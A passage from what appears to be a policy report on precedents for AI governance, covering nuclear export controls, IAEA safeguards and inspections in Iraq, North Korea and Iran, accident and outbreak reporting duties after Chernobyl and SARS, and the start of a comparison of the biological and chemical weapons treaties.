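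The group has 48 members but no treaty, permanent secretariat or power to punish anyone. Each government applies the guidelines through its own export laws, and its licensing office or courts decide whether a company may ship the goods and what happens if it ships them without permission. The group makes decisions by consensus, which reassures governments that others will not outvote them but also lets one member block a change. Wasil and colleagues report that Russia has been accused of blocking updates to the control lists in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a similar group for conventional arms and dual-use technology.

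The system is weakest where a country has no effective licensing authority, or where the government itself wants the sale. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's smuggling network had centrifuge parts for Libya made at a factory in Malaysia, which was not a member and had few relevant controls. In 2004, after the network was exposed, the UN Security Council ordered every country to control such exports. Russia's own government wanted to supply India, and in 2001 it shipped reactor fuel there under an exception for safety emergencies. Nearly all the other members thought the exception did not apply, but they could not stop the shipment.

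### The exception for India and the charge of a cartel

In September 2008 the suppliers exempted India, the country whose test had led to the group's creation, from the rule requiring safeguards on all nuclear material. The United States had pressed hard for the exemption because it wanted closer relations with India and a share of its reactor market. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and several others resisted until the last days. In return India agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities, accept safeguards on the civilian ones, follow the group's export guidelines and continue its voluntary halt to testing.

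Supporters argued that India was never going to give up its nuclear weapons, had not spread the technology to others, and would now have more of its reactors under inspection. These were real gains, but India could now import uranium for its civilian reactors and save its own for weapons. Countries that had renounced nuclear weapons also saw India get much the same access to trade after refusing to renounce them. China has since gone on building reactors in Pakistan, citing an agreement from before it joined the group in 2004. When India applied for membership in 2016, China blocked it.

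The 2008 decision strengthened an old complaint from developing countries that the group is a cartel. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promises its members the fullest possible exchange of peaceful nuclear technology, and these countries object that the sellers decide what that means without the buyers. The suppliers reply that they do not fix prices or divide up customers, and that buyers who accept safeguards can still get reactors and fuel.

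The charge that these suppliers act as a cartel is weak economically, since a cartel restricts sales to raise profits and these governments often give up profitable sales. It is much stronger as a complaint about fairness, because the sellers wrote the rules and then waived the most important one for a large customer with powerful allies. A group of suppliers can act sooner than a treaty conference, but the countries it leaves out have little reason to regard its rules as their own.

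### Who could say no

Both norms lasted because national authorities could enforce them. A biologist who ignored the guidelines could lose an NIH grant, and an exporter who ignored the suppliers' lists could lose a licence or go to prison. This enforcement didn't require an international authority or a new treaty.

The moratorium of 1974 is the best counterexample, since scientists outside France observed it under little more than peer pressure. But it applied to a small number of people, most of whom knew each other, and lasted a few months. Informal rules seem to need more support as they last longer, become harder to follow and apply to more people. A national enforcer does not help when the government itself is the likely violator, as the Soviet weapons programme and Russia's fuel shipment showed.

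Vermeer suggests that the governance of genetic engineering could be a model for AI that is widely accessible but potentially very dangerous. The comparison works less well for the largest AI companies, which rely mainly on private investors and customers, so no research funder has the leverage over them that NIH had over biologists. A government that wanted to enforce their voluntary commitments would probably need something closer to an export licence, which a company must have before it can go ahead.

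## The International Atomic Energy Agency

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's members require most of their customers to accept safeguards, but leave inspections to the IAEA. The agency, based in Vienna with 180 member states, is the model for people who want an "IAEA for AI". It is much weaker than the authority American officials proposed in 1946, and it gained most of its inspection powers only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, 13 years after the agency was founded.

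### From ownership to inspection

In December 1945 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom agreed to create a United Nations commission on controlling atomic energy. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that the Soviet Union was already secretly working on its own bomb, using information that spies had stolen from Los Alamos.

Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, led the committee that drafted an American plan. In March 1946 the committee recommended an international authority that would own all fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb. It thought inspection was a poor way to control national programmes. The same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so inspectors at a national plant would have to judge what its owners intended. If the international authority alone were allowed to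 run such plants, finding a national one would be a clear warning. The Y-12 National Security Complex points out that the IAEA uses inspection today.

Acheson and Lilienthal left out enforcement to avoid suggesting that they distrusted Moscow, but the American negotiator, Bernard Baruch, added it. In June 1946 he told the commission that violators should face "immediate and certain" punishment, with no veto in the Security Council, according to OSTI's *International control*, a US government history. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty banning nuclear weapons instead.

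The Soviet Union wanted to keep its veto and wanted countries to abolish nuclear weapons before setting up any authority. It argued that the talks could not be fair while only the United States had the bomb, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The Americans wanted working controls before they gave up their bombs. The Soviet Union would have had to stop its own project under the Baruch Plan while the United States was still armed, whereas Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to disarm in return for a promise that nobody could yet check.

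The plan probably failed more because of the order of its steps than because of the veto, which usually gets much of the blame. Punishing a great power would have meant war with or without a veto, and Stalin had little reason to abandon a bomb project that was making progress. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

President Dwight Eisenhower tried something easier in December 1953. In his Atoms for Peace speech at the United Nations, he proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would supply it to other countries for electricity, medicine and farming. The historian Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, argues that Eisenhower wanted to share civilian technology and slow the spread of weapons, but also to make nuclear development look legitimate and draw attention away from its military side.

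After the IAEA opened in 1957, countries that received nuclear material or equipment through the agency had to let inspectors check how they used it, but could keep the rest of their nuclear programmes private. They could also go directly to the United States or the Soviet Union for a reactor. As a result, the early inspectors had little to inspect. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that safeguards began with research reactors alone and only later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities. He found that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems had replaced a weaker one.

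The Non-Proliferation Treaty made the largest change. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, including what they had produced themselves. In return, they were promised access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers agreed to negotiate towards disarmament. Those five let the IAEA inspect only what they volunteer. In India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, the agency inspects only particular facilities and materials, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

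### How safeguards work

In a country that has joined the treaty as a non-nuclear state, the process has six steps.

1. The government declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and gives the agency the design of each facility. Iran, for example, has declared 22 facilities.
2. Each facility keeps accounts, much as a bank does. Staff take the opening stock, add what has arrived, subtract what has left, and compare the result with what they measure at the next stocktaking.
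3. Inspectors put seals on containers and install cameras, so that nobody can move material between visits without leaving a trace.
4. Inspectors visit to check the books, weigh and sample the material, examine the seals, and confirm that the building matches its declared design.
5. The agency's director general reports the results to its Board of Governors, on which 35 countries sit. The Board decides whether a country has broken its agreement.
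6. If it has, the Board must report the country to the United Nations Security Council. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) explains that the Board has wide discretion over when to do so, and that the Council can act only with nine votes and no veto.

The agency measures nuclear material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a country could make a bomb, allowing for losses in production. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235 is the form that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises its share from the natural 0.7%. The agency aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

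Accounting alone cannot meet such a goal at a large plant. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors could not tell from the books whether ten bombs' worth of plutonium was missing or the measurements were slightly off.

If the 80 kg is one standard deviation, the typical size of an honest error, and the agency accepts a 5% risk of accusing an honest plant, it should raise the alarm only when at least 132 kg seems to be missing. If someone took 8 kg, the alarm would go off about 6% of the time, compared with 5% if nobody had taken anything. A thief would have to take about 263 kg for the chance of detection to reach 95%.

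| | One stocktaking a year | One a month |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium handled between stocktakings | 8,000 kg | 667 kg |
| Typical error at 1% | 80 kg | 6.7 kg |
| Chance of noticing 8 kg taken at once | 6% | 33% |
| Theft with a 95% chance of detection | 263 kg | 22 kg |

More frequent stocktaking helps a good deal against a sudden theft, but much less against a thief who takes 0.7 kg a month, a tenth of the monthly error. Inspectors therefore also need seals and cameras. If a seal is intact and a camera has recorded nobody near the store, they can rely on their last measurement. If they lose that unbroken record, which the agency calls "continuity of knowledge", they have to find the material and measure it again.

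None of these methods will find a plant that a government has never declared. Baker explains that to find one, the agency depends heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies, which have spies and better satellites.

### Staff and money

The IAEA employs around 2,500 people. The Korea Times' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026) puts the number of inspectors at about 800, though that figure probably includes safeguards staff who seldom travel. In 2024 the IAEA made more than 3,000 verification visits and checks at over 1,300 sites. Its staff also set safety standards, help countries with cancer treatment and farming, and handle accident reports under conventions adopted after Chernobyl.

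*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) sets the regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, including €171.4 million for verification. Member states refused even an increase for inflation, which cut the proposed budget by €51 million over two years. The IAEA (2025) estimated that full monitoring of Iran alone, under the 2015 nuclear deal and its extra inspection rules, would cost €10.4 million a year, of which €4.6 million would come from voluntary contributions.

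In June 2026, more than half of the agency's members had not paid that year's dues, and it had only enough money to operate until mid-August, according to the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). The United States and China together owe 45% of the total, and both have been paying late. The agency was still sending out inspectors in September, but either country could evidently weaken it badly just by withholding its dues.

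### Iraq before and after 1991

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections. During the 1980s inspectors regularly visited its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found all the declared nuclear material accounted for. In other buildings at Tuwaitha and at other sites, Iraqi scientists were secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. The agency had a legal right to request special inspections, but it had never used it to look for a hidden plant.

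After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also started a crash programme to make a bomb from the highly enriched fuel in its inspected reactors before the inspectors noticed. The 1991 Gulf War stopped this effort. Inspectors then uncovered Iraq's wider weapons programme because the Security Council had given them the right to go anywhere in the defeated country, a right they have nowhere else.

Baker thinks the near miss in Iraq drove governments to strengthen the whole system. Their main reform was the Additional Protocol of 1997, an agreement that a country can choose to add to its ordinary safeguards. It requires the government to report on uranium mines, nuclear research and factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit such places at short notice, often 24 hours, and take swabs to look for traces of undeclared work. Without a protocol, the agency can usually confirm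 only that declared material is still in peaceful use. It drew this narrower conclusion for 31 states in 2024.

In 2023 Baker found no known major failure of safeguards in countries with the Additional Protocol. This is encouraging, but there had been few known attempts to cheat, and a successful one might have gone undetected. The governments most willing to sign up are also probably the least likely to want a bomb.

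The inspectors returned to Iraq in 2002 after a four-year absence. In March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the director general, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. This did not stop the United States, which had already decided on war, from invading with Britain within two weeks. American investigators later confirmed that there had been no such programme.

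### North Korea

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but admitted inspectors only in 1992. It said it had separated less than 100 g of plutonium, all on one occasion. The agency's laboratories analysed samples from the site and found signs that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. The agency used American satellite photographs to pick out two places where waste from the separation might be, and asked to inspect them. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced it would leave the treaty.

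The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which did little more than urge it to cooperate. The following year North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel and new reactors. IAEA inspectors watched the closed plants until 2002, when the deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The country then expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In September 2026 the current director general, Rafael Grossi, said that North Korea's weapons programme was continuing, as *AIEA estima que capacidade de energia nuclear pode mais que triplicar* (2026) reports.

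Inspection itself worked quite well in North Korea. The agency caught the false declaration within months, and the freeze stopped plutonium production at the known plants for about eight years. But inspectors could stay only while the government let them, and nobody was willing to risk a war to keep them there.

### Iran and the bombed plants

An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. In 2006 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, which ordered it to stop some of its work and then imposed sanctions. The 2015 deal lifted most of the sanctions in return for limits on enrichment and unusually extensive inspections. The United States withdrew in 2018, although according to Wasil and colleagues, IAEA reports showed that Iran was still complying. Iran then began to exceed the limits, and in February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

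Inspectors could still measure Iran's uranium. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60% in June 2025, and inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. At 60%, the whole stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90% enriched, so Iran had already done most of the enrichment work needed to reach that level.

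On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined the bombing on 22 June.

| Date | What happened to inspections |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | The IAEA stops work when the attacks begin and withdraws all its inspectors |
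| July 2025 | Iran passes a law suspending cooperation |
| September 2025 | Iran and the IAEA agree in Cairo on how to resume |
| November 2025 | The Board passes a critical resolution, and Iran ends the Cairo agreement |
| February 2026 | The United States and Israel attack again, and the IAEA stops all inspections |
| June 2026 | Inspectors return, but only to the Bushehr power plant |
| September 2026 | The Board reports Iran to the Security Council, and inspectors visit Bushehr again |

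At the Board's meeting on 19 November 2026, Western governments were still pressing Iran to open the bombed sites (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). By then, the agency had gone 17 months without checking material it aims to check monthly. According to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, the agency believes that more than 200 kg of the 60% uranium is at one site, but it cannot confirm this. Commercial satellite pictures have shown regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran stored some of the uranium, but not what the vehicles were carrying.

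Iran blames its attackers for the loss of access. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026) argued that nobody could safely admit inspectors to sites under threat of attack, and that the agency had itself withdrawn them for safety reasons. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States replied that the agency saw no technical or safety reason to stay away any longer.

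Najafi's argument is reasonable for the months of bombing and for the damaged plants. It is weaker for the 13 declared facilities that the June 2025 attacks did not hit, since inspectors have seen only Bushehr since February 2026. Iran could also report where its uranium is without letting anyone in. It may well fear that the report would give Israel and the United States a list of targets, which is understandable, but an inspection system cannot work if a government will not say what it has.

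The Cairo agreement might have restored some access, but Iran ended it without taking any steps to carry it out, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. In November 2026 the agency suggested that inspectors could return gradually, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Later that month, Iran's nuclear chief replied that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks, The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reports.

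The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, which probably made it harder for Iran to produce more enriched uranium. They also ended the checks on the uranium it already had. A small hidden plant might be enough to finish enriching that uranium, and the agency has never learned exactly where Iran's fourth declared enrichment plant is. It is therefore unclear whether the strikes left Iran further from a bomb, but outsiders now know much less about how close it is. Other governments that fear an attack may become more reluctant to tell inspectors where their material is.

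### Did the agency or the great powers do the work?

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. The agency's defenders argue that inspections helped to prevent this, because countries had less reason to build bombs when they could see that their neighbours were not building them.

Critics give the great powers most of the credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their weapons work. The Soviet Union restrained its allies too. The agency also depended on outsiders to find the largest secret programmes, Iraq's after a war and Iran's through an exile group. Röhrlich observes that governments adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones available.

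The two referrals of Iran are good evidence for the critics' view of enforcement. After the first, in 2006, Russia and China voted for sanctions in the Security Council. In September 2026 the Board reported Iran again, by 23 votes to three, but Russia and China voted against. The Council is unlikely to act, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). The agency followed the same procedure both times, and the main difference was in what Russia and China wanted.

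The critics' case is much weaker on the agency's value as a source of information. Analysis at the agency's own laboratories showed that North Korea's declaration was false, and its inspectors were right about Iraq in 2003 when American intelligence was wrong. Few of the roughly 180 countries under safeguards would let American or Russian officials inspect all their nuclear plants, and their neighbours might not believe the results. South Africa needed someone to confirm that it had dismantled its six bombs, and the IAEA could do so in the early 1990s because it did not belong to any one government.

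The agency can also outlast a hostile government. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in Syria that the IAEA later judged very likely to have been an undeclared reactor. Bashar al-Assad's government for years refused to explain the building, and a referral to the Security Council in 2011 produced no result. After Assad fell, the new government cooperated, and in September 2026 Grossi said that the old safeguards questions were resolved, according to Dünya's *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı*.

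## Duties to report accidents after Chernobyl and SARS

IAEA inspectors check what a government has declared, but people downwind of a burning reactor need a warning within hours. A few neighbours and rivals had their own agreements, such as the US–Soviet accidents agreement of 1971, but no worldwide treaty required a warning until 1986. Governments adopted one that year after the Soviet Union kept quiet about Chernobyl. China's late disclosure of the deadly respiratory disease SARS in 2003 likewise pushed governments to strengthen their rules on reporting outbreaks.

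### How Sweden found out

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on Saturday 26 April 1986. On Monday morning, workers leaving the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden set off radiation alarms at the exit. Forsmark's reactors showed nothing abnormal, which suggested that the workers had picked up the contamination while walking across open ground.

The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) describes the next few hours. A research centre 200 km away also reported high readings. A defence laboratory that normally looked for nuclear tests analysed an air filter from Stockholm, and the mixture of radioactive substances indicated a reactor accident. Weather data showed that the air had come from the western Soviet Union. By about 1 p.m., three hours after the institute heard from Forsmark, the Swedes had ruled out their own reactors and listed five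 possible Soviet sites, including Chernobyl.

Sweden's embassy in Moscow asked the Soviet authorities about an accident, and they denied there had been one, according to the Kyiv Post. That evening the Soviet news agency TASS announced in a few sentences that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl. The White House said that Moscow had apparently not told the United States about the accident through diplomatic channels, UPI (1986) reported.

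Soviet leaders were themselves misinformed at first. The first official report to the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, said that the fire was out and that nobody needed to leave the nearby city, according to the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019). By Monday, 28 April, they knew that this was wrong. The Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo, April 28, 1986* (1986) records the prime minister saying that the radioactive cloud had reached Vilnius, then a Soviet city, the day before. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, wanted a quick announcement. Anatoly Dobrynin, the former ambassador to Washington, pointed out that the Americans would notice the cloud anyway. Another member suggested telling friendly countries because they bought Soviet reactors. Nobody in the record proposed warning neighbouring countries so that they could protect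 their people.

Boris Shcherbina, who led the Soviet investigation, later said that officials had not understood the scale of the accident or realised that contamination would cross the border. His explanation is believable for the first day, but much less so for Monday. The officials who misled the Swedish embassy may not have known the truth, since the head of the KGB told the Politburo that only a small circle knew it.

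### A treaty in six months

On 21 May 1986 the IAEA's Board called for experts to draft two agreements, one on reporting nuclear accidents and one on emergency assistance. Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna on 21 July and agreed on both texts by 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986) reported that the agency's members adopted them on 26 September and that the United States, the Soviet Union and 48 other countries signed at once. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident took effect on 27 October, six months after the Chernobyl explosion.

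The drafters could draw on earlier guidelines and on bilateral agreements between several European neighbours. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, IAEA members considered a treaty but expected it to take a long time. They asked experts to write voluntary guidelines first, partly so that negotiators could use them later, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006). The IAEA published guidelines on assistance in 1984 and on reporting in 1985.

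Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) say in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House, that Cold War tensions had blocked binding conventions until the Chernobyl disaster. They give the IAEA part of the credit for the conventions that followed because it offered governments a place to negotiate. On notification, the agencies' own history suggests instead that governments put off a treaty because they thought it would be slow.

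The convention also took effect quickly because it needed the consent of only three countries and left out compensation. West European governments said they had lost hundreds of millions of dollars, mainly in contaminated food, and Moscow refused to consider paying. If the negotiators had tried to settle compensation too, the talks would probably still have been going on in October.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers how countries regulate and run their power plants, came out of the same agency and largely the same disaster, but governments did not adopt it until 1994. It too has no penalties and relies on countries reviewing one another's reports. An existing agency evidently helps most when governments want a narrow treaty.

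The Soviet Union had helped write the voluntary guidelines and then failed to follow them. When reporters asked Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, whether the convention would have made a difference in April, he replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation".

### Which accidents count

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or probably will, and the material may cross a border in amounts that could matter for safety in another country. It covers any reactor "wherever located", including military ones. It also covers fuel plants, nuclear waste, transport, medical and industrial sources, and power supplies in satellites.

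The government responsible must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the countries that may be affected what has happened, when and where. It must then promptly send what it knows about the cause, the amount and type of material released, the weather, radiation readings and protective measures, and keep that information up to date. The IAEA passes the first warning on to its other members and gives them the details if they ask. Each country must keep a contact point available at all times.

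Each government decides for itself whether it must report an accident, as under the 1971 agreement. Italy's expert objected to this during the drafting and wanted a duty to report any significant release, whether or not it crossed a border. The Netherlands asked countries to report, at least voluntarily, every accident that led to emergency measures outside the plant. The conference sent this idea to the Board for later discussion.

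The Dutch test was better in one important way, because it depended on whether an evacuation had happened rather than on a forecast of where the cloud would go. If it had been binding, Moscow would have had to report Chernobyl by 27 April, when it evacuated the nearby city of Pripyat, even if it believed no contamination would cross the border. Under the convention as adopted, Moscow could have claimed for another day that it expected no contamination abroad.

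The convention's main omission is accidents with nuclear weapons. Until the day before the final session, the American expert had instructions to oppose including them. The compromise was Article 3, which says countries "may notify" others of accidents that the convention does not cover. All five recognised nuclear powers promised to report weapons accidents that seemed likely to affect a neighbour. Sweden accepted this "only with the greatest reluctance". France said it would have preferred to cover every nuclear accident, but also claimed an implicit right to withhold information that might endanger its security.

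The American expert argued that weapons accidents were too small a hazard to need detailed rules. They have done far less damage than Chernobyl, but American bombers carrying nuclear weapons had crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, and both crashes scattered plutonium on foreign soil. The compromise still seems to have been worth making, since a convention without the nuclear powers would have left out many of the world's reactors.

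### Fukushima and a cloud without an owner

The convention now has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. The IAEA runs a response centre around the clock and holds exercises, including a 2005 simulation of a serious accident at a Romanian plant.

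When a tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, Japan alerted the IAEA the same day. This was a fairly easy test of the duty to report, because the world was watching the disaster on television. A harder test came in April, when the plant's operator released thousands of tonnes of mildly contaminated water into the Pacific to make room for more dangerous water. South Korea complained that nobody had warned it. *Nuclear watchdog slams Japan reaction to Fukushima* reports that IAEA experts also criticised Japan for never implementing a convention on nuclear emergencies. The article describes rules for helping an affected country, so the experts may have meant the assistance convention.

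In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal not normally in the air. Governments sent their readings to the IAEA, which pooled and shared them with its members, according to Nuclear Engineering International. France's nuclear regulator noted that no country had admitted to being the source, although it said the convention required the country responsible to do so (*ASN's Ruthenium 106 in the ambient air in France*). Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia* (2019) reports that a 2019 study identified Russia's Mayak plant, which reprocesses spent nuclear fuel, as the likely source, and that Russia denies this.

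Radioactivity levels over Europe were too low to endanger the public, so even a government that admitted the release could argue that the duty to report did not apply. That might be a fair reading of the text. But 31 years after Chernobyl, Europeans again had to use air filters and wind patterns to work out where a radioactive cloud had come from.

### Reporting disease

SARS appeared in Guangdong province in southern China in November 2002. China reported it to the World Health Organization (WHO) in February 2003, after rumours had reached the agency. Later that month an infected doctor from Guangdong stayed at a hotel in Hong Kong, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. Officials in Beijing went on hiding cases until April, when a military surgeon exposed the cover-up. The government then sacked the health minister and Beijing's mayor. The disease killed 774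 people worldwide.

When SARS broke out, the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on outbreaks, required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China's silence did not clearly break them. WHO members had been discussing a revision since 1995. After SARS they finished it in two years, and the new regulations took effect in June 2007.

A government must now ask four questions about an unusual outbreak or other health emergency:

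1. Is its effect on public health serious?
2. Is it unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. It must always report smallpox, SARS, new types of human influenza and polio caused by the wild virus. National officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent report before the 24-hour limit begins, so three days can pass between when they first hear of an outbreak and when they notify the WHO. Local officials may have delayed before that.

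The regulations also let the WHO use unofficial reports, such as those from journalists or doctors. It must ask the government concerned to confirm them, and the government must at least acknowledge the request within 24 hours. If the government will not cooperate and the danger justifies it, the WHO may share what it knows with other countries.

The WHO's director-general can declare an international emergency after consulting a committee of experts, even if the affected country objects. The declaration comes with non-binding advice to governments on matters such as travel and trade.

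| | Nuclear convention, 1986 | Health regulations, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Test for reporting | A release that may cross a border and matter for safety there | Yes to two of four questions, or one of four listed diseases |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after assessment |
| Unofficial reports | No procedure | The WHO can use them and demand a reply |
| Public alarm | The IAEA passes on the government's notice | The WHO can declare an emergency over the government's objection |
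| Penalty for silence | None | None |

### The first month of COVID-19

The new rules worked only partly when COVID-19 appeared in the Chinese city of Wuhan. Doctors there had noticed a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases by late December 2019. On 31 December the WHO found a public notice about them on the city health commission's website. It asked China for confirmation on 1 January 2020, and China replied on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline. The WHO alerted other governments two days later.

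That was still much faster than in 2003, when the delay was about three months, probably largely because of the power to use unofficial reports. China's later reporting was less satisfactory. Chinese laboratories had decoded the virus's genome days before a scientist in Shanghai published it on 11 January, apparently without permission. China did not publicly confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. Meanwhile, police in Wuhan had reprimanded a doctor for warning his colleagues.

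The WHO's emergency committee split when it met on 22 and 23 January. The director-general declared an emergency on 30 January, when there were fewer than 100 known cases outside China. An independent panel set up at the request of the WHO's members later concluded that he could have done so a week earlier, and that many governments did little in February, after the declaration. Wilkinson and colleagues treat the pandemic as a cautionary case in which the WHO had no enforcement power and governments argued over blame. That is a fair description of the wider response, but quicker enforcement by the WHO would not have helped governments that waited after being warned.

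### Why governments stay silent

Governments have good reason to expect travel and trade restrictions if they report an outbreak honestly. When India reported an outbreak of plague in 1994, other countries cancelled flights and stopped buying its food, and by common estimates India lost nearly $2 billion. In November 2021 South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19, and within days dozens of countries had banned travellers from southern Africa.

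Fear of blame starts below the national government. The first report on Chernobyl misled the Politburo, and local officials in China had reason to hide both SARS and COVID-19 from their superiors. An international duty to report binds only the national government, which may not know about the accident yet.

In an example with invented numbers, reporting an outbreak costs a government $1 billion in lost trade. If the government stays silent and nobody finds out, the outbreak has a 10% chance of growing and doing $5 billion of damage at home, an expected cost of $0.5 billion. Silence is then cheaper for that government, even if the outbreak could cost other countries far more. If outsiders discover the outbreak early, they help contain it, but the government still loses the $1 billion in trade, plus another $0.5 billion because nobody trusts it.

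| Trade lost when the outbreak is known | Cost of reporting | Cost of silence, no chance of discovery | Cost of silence, 80% chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $1.3 billion |
| $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.9 billion |

With the larger trade loss, reporting costs less than concealment once the chance of discovery passes 50%. If other countries halve their trade restrictions, even a small chance of discovery is enough to make reporting cost less. Independent monitoring therefore gives governments a reason to report first, as well as providing a second source of news. Dobrynin's remark about the Americans shows that real officials do think of this.

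Under the health regulations, the WHO can act on unofficial reports, and countries must restrict travel and trade no more than necessary and explain any serious restrictions. The first provision has worked better, because governments under pressure at home close borders whatever the WHO advises, as they did to South Africa. The nuclear convention has neither provision, but radioactive clouds are hard to hide because air filters detect them. Both systems would be much weaker for an accident that left no trace abroad, a problem that also complicates the choice of reporting thresholds for AI.

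### The 2024 amendments and the American exit

WHO members amended the regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025. The amendments created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for a disease that is spreading widely or is likely to, and that threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. They require each country to name an authority to coordinate its work under the regulations. They also set up a committee to help countries carry out the rules, and promise poorer countries more help with money and medical supplies.

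The promised help may make governments slightly more willing to report. But the amendments kept the 24-hour limit, added no penalty for missing it, and did not give the WHO the right to send investigators without the government's consent. An extra alert level would have done little to prevent China's delays in January 2020.

The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, saying they threatened its sovereignty, although they do not let the WHO order lockdowns or vaccinations. In January 2026 it announced that it had completed its withdrawal from the WHO. The regulations bind WHO members unless they opt out, but a non-member has to accept them separately, so the United States is probably no longer bound even by the 2005 version. It can still report outbreaks voluntarily, roughly as the Soviet Union could have reported the Chernobyl accident under the IAEA's guidelines in April 1986.

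## The biological and chemical weapons treaties

The health regulations require governments to report outbreaks, including deliberate ones, but do not ban preparations for causing one. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans such preparations but has no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons and has an inspection agency, the OPCW in The Hague. Comparing the two treaties is the closest arms control comes to an experiment on what inspectors add.

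Comparing the two treaties is a rough experiment, because governments wrote them 21 years apart, one during the Cold War and one just after it. Governments also chose which weapons to inspect. They may have accepted inspectors for chemical weapons because those weapons were easier to find, or because they no longer wanted them.

### Why the biological treaty has no inspectors

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological and chemical weapons in war, but countries could still make and keep them. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately, because talks on banning both together had stalled. President Nixon renounced American biological weapons in November 1969, partly because a country with nuclear weapons seemed to have little use for them. In 1971 the Soviet Union accepted a separate treaty on biological weapons, which no disaster had prompted. It opened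 for signature in April 1972, and the chemical treaty took another two decades.

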